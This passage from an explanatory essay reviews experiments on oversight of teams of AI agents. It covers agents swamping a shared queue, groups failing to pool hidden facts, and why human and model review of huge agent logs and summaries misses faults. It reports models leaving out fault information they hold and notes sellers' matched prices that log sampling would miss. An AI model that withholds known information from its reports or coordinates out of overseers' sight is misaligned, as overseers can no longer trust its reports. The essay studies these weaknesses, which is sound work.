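This also weakens the claim that limiting a component's inputs limits the information available to it. That information includes everything the component can observe, such as a public list of prices, and not only the messages developers route to it.

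In another experiment, the agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A test of one agent would probably have found nothing wrong, because asking often is a reasonable tactic for a single agent. The tactic fails when every agent uses it, and copies of one model are likely to choose the same tactic. In a separate test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

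The third experiment tested whether groups could pool what they knew. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

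The PACE test of hidden clues found the same weakness in a small open model, and Anthropic found it in most of the much stronger models it tried. Every message was readable, and every agent could solve the problem when it had the facts, but the group failed because agents left out decisive facts or gave them too little weight. A person who reads the discussion may see a sensible consensus unless they also know which facts each agent left out. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and persuaded a correct minority to change its view.

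Anthropic designed these situations to find failures, so they don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. The agents were also equals with no fixed order of work. Anthropic says that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, as the components of a fixed pipeline do. An orchestrator that could see every agent might have prevented the flood of requests, but it would be the kind of broad, powerful combiner that worried Ngo.

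### Forty thousand pages

All of these failures leave traces that somebody could find by reading the whole record. For large teams, that is a lot of reading. In a further experiment, Anthropic gave 45 Claude agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, and the run used about 27 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 500 words to a page, that comes to

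27,000,000 × 0.75 / 500 = 40,500 pages

A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 1,350 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work, to read the text. The estimate is rough because much of the text is code, which has fewer words per token. The record would be longer if it included everything the agents' tools returned.

Most runs are much shorter but still longer than what people read closely. The records that Cemri and colleagues' experts studied averaged more than 15,000 lines, or about 300 pages at 50 lines to a page. The six experts each spent more than 20 hours on a set of 150. Even if they divided the set among them, they had around 50 minutes for each record, which is only enough to skim 300 pages.

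So models do most of the reading. In Anthropic's search for flaws, the agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. The model that Cemri and colleagues used in place of the experts found 77% of the failures the experts had marked. If a team's work contained 10 serious faults in 1,000 subtasks, a model that found 77% of them would miss two or three. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the sound subtasks, a person would receive about 57 warnings, only about 8 of them real.

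In these tests, a model labels a fault and its label can be checked against a known answer. A summary that tells a manager what a team of agents did has no such answer, and there is much less evidence on what these summaries leave out. Chen and colleagues' results on finding faults suggest that a summary that gave each agent's outputs but not its inputs would hide many causes. Shortening the record can still help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that filters out irrelevant steps before a model reads the rest, which raised GPT-5's accuracy by 17.9 points in identifying the agent at fault and 13.6 points in identifying the step. The method depends on the filter keeping the right steps, which is difficult to know before finding the fault.

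Models may also leave information they have picked up out of their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of small open models as the models read failed runs. When asked directly, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights named the faulty step in at most 14% of the short runs. A classifier that used the model's internal states found it in 48%, so the model had some information about the fault that its answers left out. When the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the fault and the parts that wrote the answer, accuracy rose to 30%. Nobody has shown whether larger models leave out as much when they write reports for people.

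Losses can also build up when one report is based on another. Hopkins and colleagues found that explanations become less faithful as an AI supply chain grows longer or wider. If a subagent's report keeps three quarters of the important facts and a lead agent's summary keeps three quarters of those, the person reading the summary gets about 56% of the important facts.

Readable logs have one advantage over a model's weights here, because a person can compare a summary with a sample of the original records. If the summaries misdescribe 10% of a team's subtasks, someone who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one bad summary (1 − 0.9²⁰). If they misdescribe only 1%, the chance falls to 18%. Sampling can catch faults that show up in a single log, but it would probably miss the matched prices, since each seller's log would look normal by itself.
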